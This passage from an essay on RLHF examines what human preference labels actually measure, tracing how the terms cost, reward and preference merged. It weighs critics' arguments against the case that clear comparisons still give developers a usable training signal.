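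The change of target affects how a developer should combine labels. Ordinary RLHF in effect ranks answers by a Borda count, in which every rater's choices count equally. If the 25 raters who marked B include everyone with liver disease, a developer concerned about harm might give their judgement more weight, because they have more to lose and may know more about the danger. In another example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write those stories.

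An advantage of a role standard is that raters can be wrong about it. If A gives a dangerous dose, it is a bad answer however many people choose it. But someone still has to judge whether a good assistant would give doses at all, and a hurried or undecided rater will judge that no more reliably than which answer is better. People also disagree about what makes a good assistant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave that for society to decide. Their argument is more convincing as an account of what raters already do than as a way to avoid the problems with labels.

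### How costs, rewards and preferences merged

The labels may often record something other than preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick trace the standard use of the word to the meeting of several fields. The term "cost" comes from control engineering, where a designer might want a machine to use as little energy as possible. Energy can be measured, and there is often a minimum amount the machine can use. The term "reward" comes from experiments on how animals learn. "Preference" comes from philosophy and economics, where people had tried since at least the seventeenth century to explain how to weigh good and bad outcomes.

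In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem showing that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, a single number for each outcome can represent them. For example, the person must be able to rank any two options and must not rank options in a circle. The theorem made it easier to connect preferences with reinforcement learning, which had developed methods for maximising a number. Early successes came in settings such as games, where the rules supply the score. RLHF replaced that score with a model of people's choices and kept the methods.

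In his lecture, Lambert argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, and that treating preferences as rewards underlies many of its biases. The second claim seems too strong, because raters who mistake a confident tone for accuracy would mislead a developer under any theory of preference. But the history helps explain why developers could adopt a single score without first showing that people's judgements fit on one scale. Lambert and colleagues also point out that "value" has two meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning it is an estimate of future reward, while in ordinary speech a human value is usually a moral principle.

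Agre (1997), in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, argued that a technical term in AI can borrow plausibility from its everyday meaning. Beck makes a milder point about economists, who can use "preference" at work to mean a pattern of choices and in everyday life to mean a feeling, as long as they remember the difference. The difference is easy to forget in the phrase "learning human preferences". Technically, the phrase can mean that a model fits a set of marks, but it sounds like a good thing because its everyday sense suggests that people will get what they want.

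According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a notion of preference broad enough to explain all of people's choices is a poor measure of what is good for them, because people also choose out of concern for things besides their own welfare, including other people, traditions and moral commitments. A paid rater's choices also reflect the rating guidelines, so they are an even poorer measure of what is good for the rater.

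### The case for a workable signal

A developer could answer that the differences between these readings matter much less in practice. Chatbots need some signal to learn from, and people can often recognise a better answer without a theory of preference. Suppose a third answer to the painkiller question tells the user to take twice the maximum dose. Nearly all raters who know the maximum would reject it, and would do so again next week. So would the designers, the pharmacists, a representative sample of the public, and anyone applying the standard of a good assistant. All the readings support the same label, so the developer can train on it without choosing between them.

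The critics largely accept this, as Ghafouri and colleagues do for clear differences in quality. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score is adequate for narrow tasks where people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also recognise that a compact score is useful, because a list of every comparison a person might make would be enormous and give little guidance in new situations. InstructGPT's large lead over GPT-3 suggests that a model can learn a great deal from labels even when nobody has settled what they mean.

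It is harder to say how many comparisons are this clear. Raters' preferences diverged on many pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and the remaining pairs include ties and slight preferences as well as obvious winners. Clear cases may also become rarer in human comparisons as chatbots improve and software checks more of the answers that are plainly right or wrong. Lambert says developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when they ask which of two poems about a goldfish is better.

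A developer comparing the poems may only need to know which one more people enjoy. The choice between giving doses and recommending a pharmacist also affects people who never rated anything, including some with liver disease.
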